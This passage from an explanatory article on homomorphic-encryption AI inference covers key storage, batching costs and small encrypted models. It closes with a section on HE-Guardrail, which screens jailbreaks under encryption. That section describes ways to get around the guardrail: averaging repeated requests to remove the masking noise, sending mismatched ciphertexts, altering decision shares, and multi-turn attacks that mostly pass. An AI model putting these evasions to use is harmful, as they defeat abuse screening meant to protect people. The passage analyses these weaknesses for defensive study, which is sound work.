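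The keys of a thousand customers would fill 45 terabytes on the server. Disks can hold that, but the keys have to reach a GPU while the request runs. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, by imec's figures, so four customers' keys would fill almost all of it, before counting the weights and the KV caches. The provider could instead load keys as needed. At 50 gigabytes per second, loading one set takes about a second, which is acceptable if the provider runs all of that customer's waiting requests before loading the next set. Serving live chat to hundreds of customers would keep the GPUs swapping keys.

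### Serving many users at once

Ordinary services are inexpensive because one GPU serves many users at once. Encrypted services can batch inputs only if they are encrypted under the same key. Lim and colleagues point out that batching in systems such as NEXUS and MOAI therefore assumes that several users share a key or that one user sends several queries at once.

A key per organization would satisfy this condition. The hospital's doctors could send their notes encrypted under one key, and the server could pack them into the same ciphertexts. But if every doctor's laptop held a copy of the secret key, a thief with one laptop and access to the ciphertexts could read everyone's notes. The hospital could instead keep the key on a small server of its own, which would encrypt and decrypt for all its staff and would not need a GPU.

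Customers with different keys can still share a GPU by taking turns, and they can use the same encoded copy of the weights. Bel-0 currently serves one request at a time, but Belfort plans multi-user serving for 2027. The company estimates from its benchmarks that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer.

If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, eight of them cost $32 an hour and produce 6,120 tokens, or about 190 per dollar. For the estimate to hold, sharing the GPUs among customers would have to make the service some 15 times cheaper. Part of this gain is plausible, because one request cannot keep eight GPUs busy. In the TurboFHE measurements, eight A100s processed a Llama prompt only 3.8 times as fast as one, so giving each GPU its own customer would roughly double the output. The remaining factor of seven must come from elsewhere,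 and no working service has demonstrated it yet.

Even at 2,800 tokens per dollar, the encrypted service costs much more per token than a busy private machine. At the same $4 an hour, imec's GLM-5.2 set-up yields about 19,000 tokens per dollar when 16 users keep it busy. The two would cost the same per token if the private machine were busy only about a seventh of the time, though the encrypted service would still be running a much weaker model. De Poorter expects dedicated hardware to make encrypted AI cheaper than in-house models by 2029. However, the planned successors, Bel-1 and Bel-2, are to have 27 and 70 billion parameters, which would push the cost per token up.

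### Smaller models

Encrypted inference is closer to everyday use for models much smaller than Llama. Google develops a compiler called HEIR, which turns an ordinary program into one that works on encrypted data. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, one of its developers, timed four trained models on a single processor thread:

| Model | Encrypted inference |
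|---|---|
| credit card fraud detector | 2 seconds |
| detector of unusual network traffic | 30 seconds |
| recommender adapted for encryption | 5 minutes |
| recognizer of a spoken keyword | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector takes 82 numbers about a transaction and passes them through three small layers. This takes half a millisecond without encryption and about 4,000 times as long with it. Encrypted inference is still fast because all the private data fit into one ciphertext and the computation ends before the levels run out, so the server never has to bootstrap. The approximations reduce precision by about two bits, and the developer can adjust the balance between precision and speed.

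GPUs shrink the gap considerably. Kun's colleagues ran the recommender in about half a second on one GPU, 50 times as long as the 10 milliseconds it takes unencrypted on an ordinary processor. None of these times includes network time or the setup and upload of each user's keys. The three larger examples need 60 to 90 gigabytes of memory, and importing a trained model is still partly manual.

A model this small would run on a laptop, so a customer who is allowed to have the weights doesn't need encryption. Hosting makes sense when the owner wants to keep the model secret. For example, a firm that sells fraud detection would not want its model to reach fraudsters, and a shop may not want to show that firm its transactions. The shop could encrypt each transaction, send it to the firm, wait two seconds and decrypt the verdict.

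### Screening prompts that nobody can read

Providers of ordinary chatbots check prompts and answers for abuse. With private inference, whether interactive or non-interactive, the provider cannot do this by reading them. This matters little for Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download and run unsupervised, but more for a stronger model that only its owner hosts.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, propose running the check itself under encryption. They are concerned with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce something that its training taught it to refuse. A guardrail is an additional program that tries to recognise such prompts. Theirs computes an encrypted score, compares it with a threshold through a polynomial sign function, and obtains an encrypted number $g$, close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one. For each token of the answer, the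 server then computes

$$Z = g\,Y + (1-g)\,R + (1-g)\,\xi,$$

where $Y$ is the one-hot vector of the model's token, $R$ is the matching token of a prepared refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", and $\xi$ is random noise. The client decrypts the answer if $g$ is 1 and the refusal if $g$ is 0. The server does not learn which of the two it sent.

The noise is needed because $g$ is never exactly 0. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the model chose the first, the refusal uses the last, and $g$ is 0.01. Without noise, the client decrypts (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99), and the 0.01 reveals the token the server tried to withhold. With noise of (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the client decrypts about (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The refusal token still has the largest value, but the noise hides the 0.01. For accepted prompts, the factor $1-g$ removes the noise.

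A client might get around this by sending the same prompt many times and averaging the results, because the noise is fresh each time. If the leftover were 0.01, a few thousand requests could be enough. The protection therefore depends on how close to zero the polynomials bring $g$, and a leftover ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many requests.

Min and colleagues built three guardrails around Llama 3 8B:

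- Llama Guard is a separate language model of the same size, which reads the prompt and scores the words "safe" and "unsafe".
- JBShield takes the model's hidden vector for the last prompt token and measures how closely it points in directions typical of harmful prompts and of jailbreaks. It blocks a prompt only if both measures are high.
- GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and computes how the weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts call for similar changes. The server has to run this backward pass under encryption.

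They tried 2,215 attacks of six kinds and 1,805 harmless prompts. An attack succeeds if the client receives a harmful answer.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeed, average | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.0% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 7.1% | 1.83% | 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 11.0% | 0.06% | 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 10.8% | 0.17% | 110 GiB |

The guardrails are weak with or without encryption, since the encrypted versions made the same decision as the unencrypted ones in 99.7% of cases. JBShield blocked 23% of the attacks on average, but only ones that the model would have refused anyway. Llama Guard worked well on some attacks and cut the success rate of one automated method from 13% to 2%. Most of the protection came from the model's own training, which stops 89% of the attacks and works under encryption without any additions.

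The extra memory needed for Llama Guard can be reduced to almost nothing. With prompts padded to 2,048 tokens, a ciphertext has room for 16 interleaved prompts. Min and colleagues give the model and the guardrail neighbouring positions in the same ciphertexts and multiply each position by the corresponding weights. This reduces a full batch from 16 prompts to eight, but a customer with a single prompt loses nothing because the other positions would have been empty.

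They also measured no added delay, because a second GPU finishes the check while the first GPU is still generating a 200-token answer. That holds for a service that releases the whole answer at the end, but one that streams tokens, as Bel-0 does, would have to hold back the first token until the check is complete.

The method assumes a client that follows the encryption protocol but may encrypt any text. The provider would have to ensure that the guardrail and the model use the same ciphertext. Otherwise, a client could encrypt harmless text for the guardrail and a different prompt for the model. In an interactive protocol, the parties could also evaluate a guardrail on shares, but the client would hold a share of the decision. Without protection against malicious behavior, the client could alter that share and turn a refusal into an acceptance.

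All three guardrails let through more than 98% of attacks spread over several messages, and about 16% of these attacks succeeded with or without a guardrail. An ordinary provider can have its staff read suspicious conversations, but Min and colleagues note that encryption rules this out. The provider of an encrypted service also doesn't learn when its filter refuses a request, so it cannot suspend a customer after fifty refused attempts or notice that a new kind of jailbreak is spreading. The customer sees every refusal and can keep rewording the prompt.

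Reporting the filter's decision to the provider would fix this but weaken privacy. The provider chooses the filter, and the client cannot tell which one the server runs, so a channel meant to reveal whether a prompt is a jailbreak could also reveal whether a clinical note mentions HIV.
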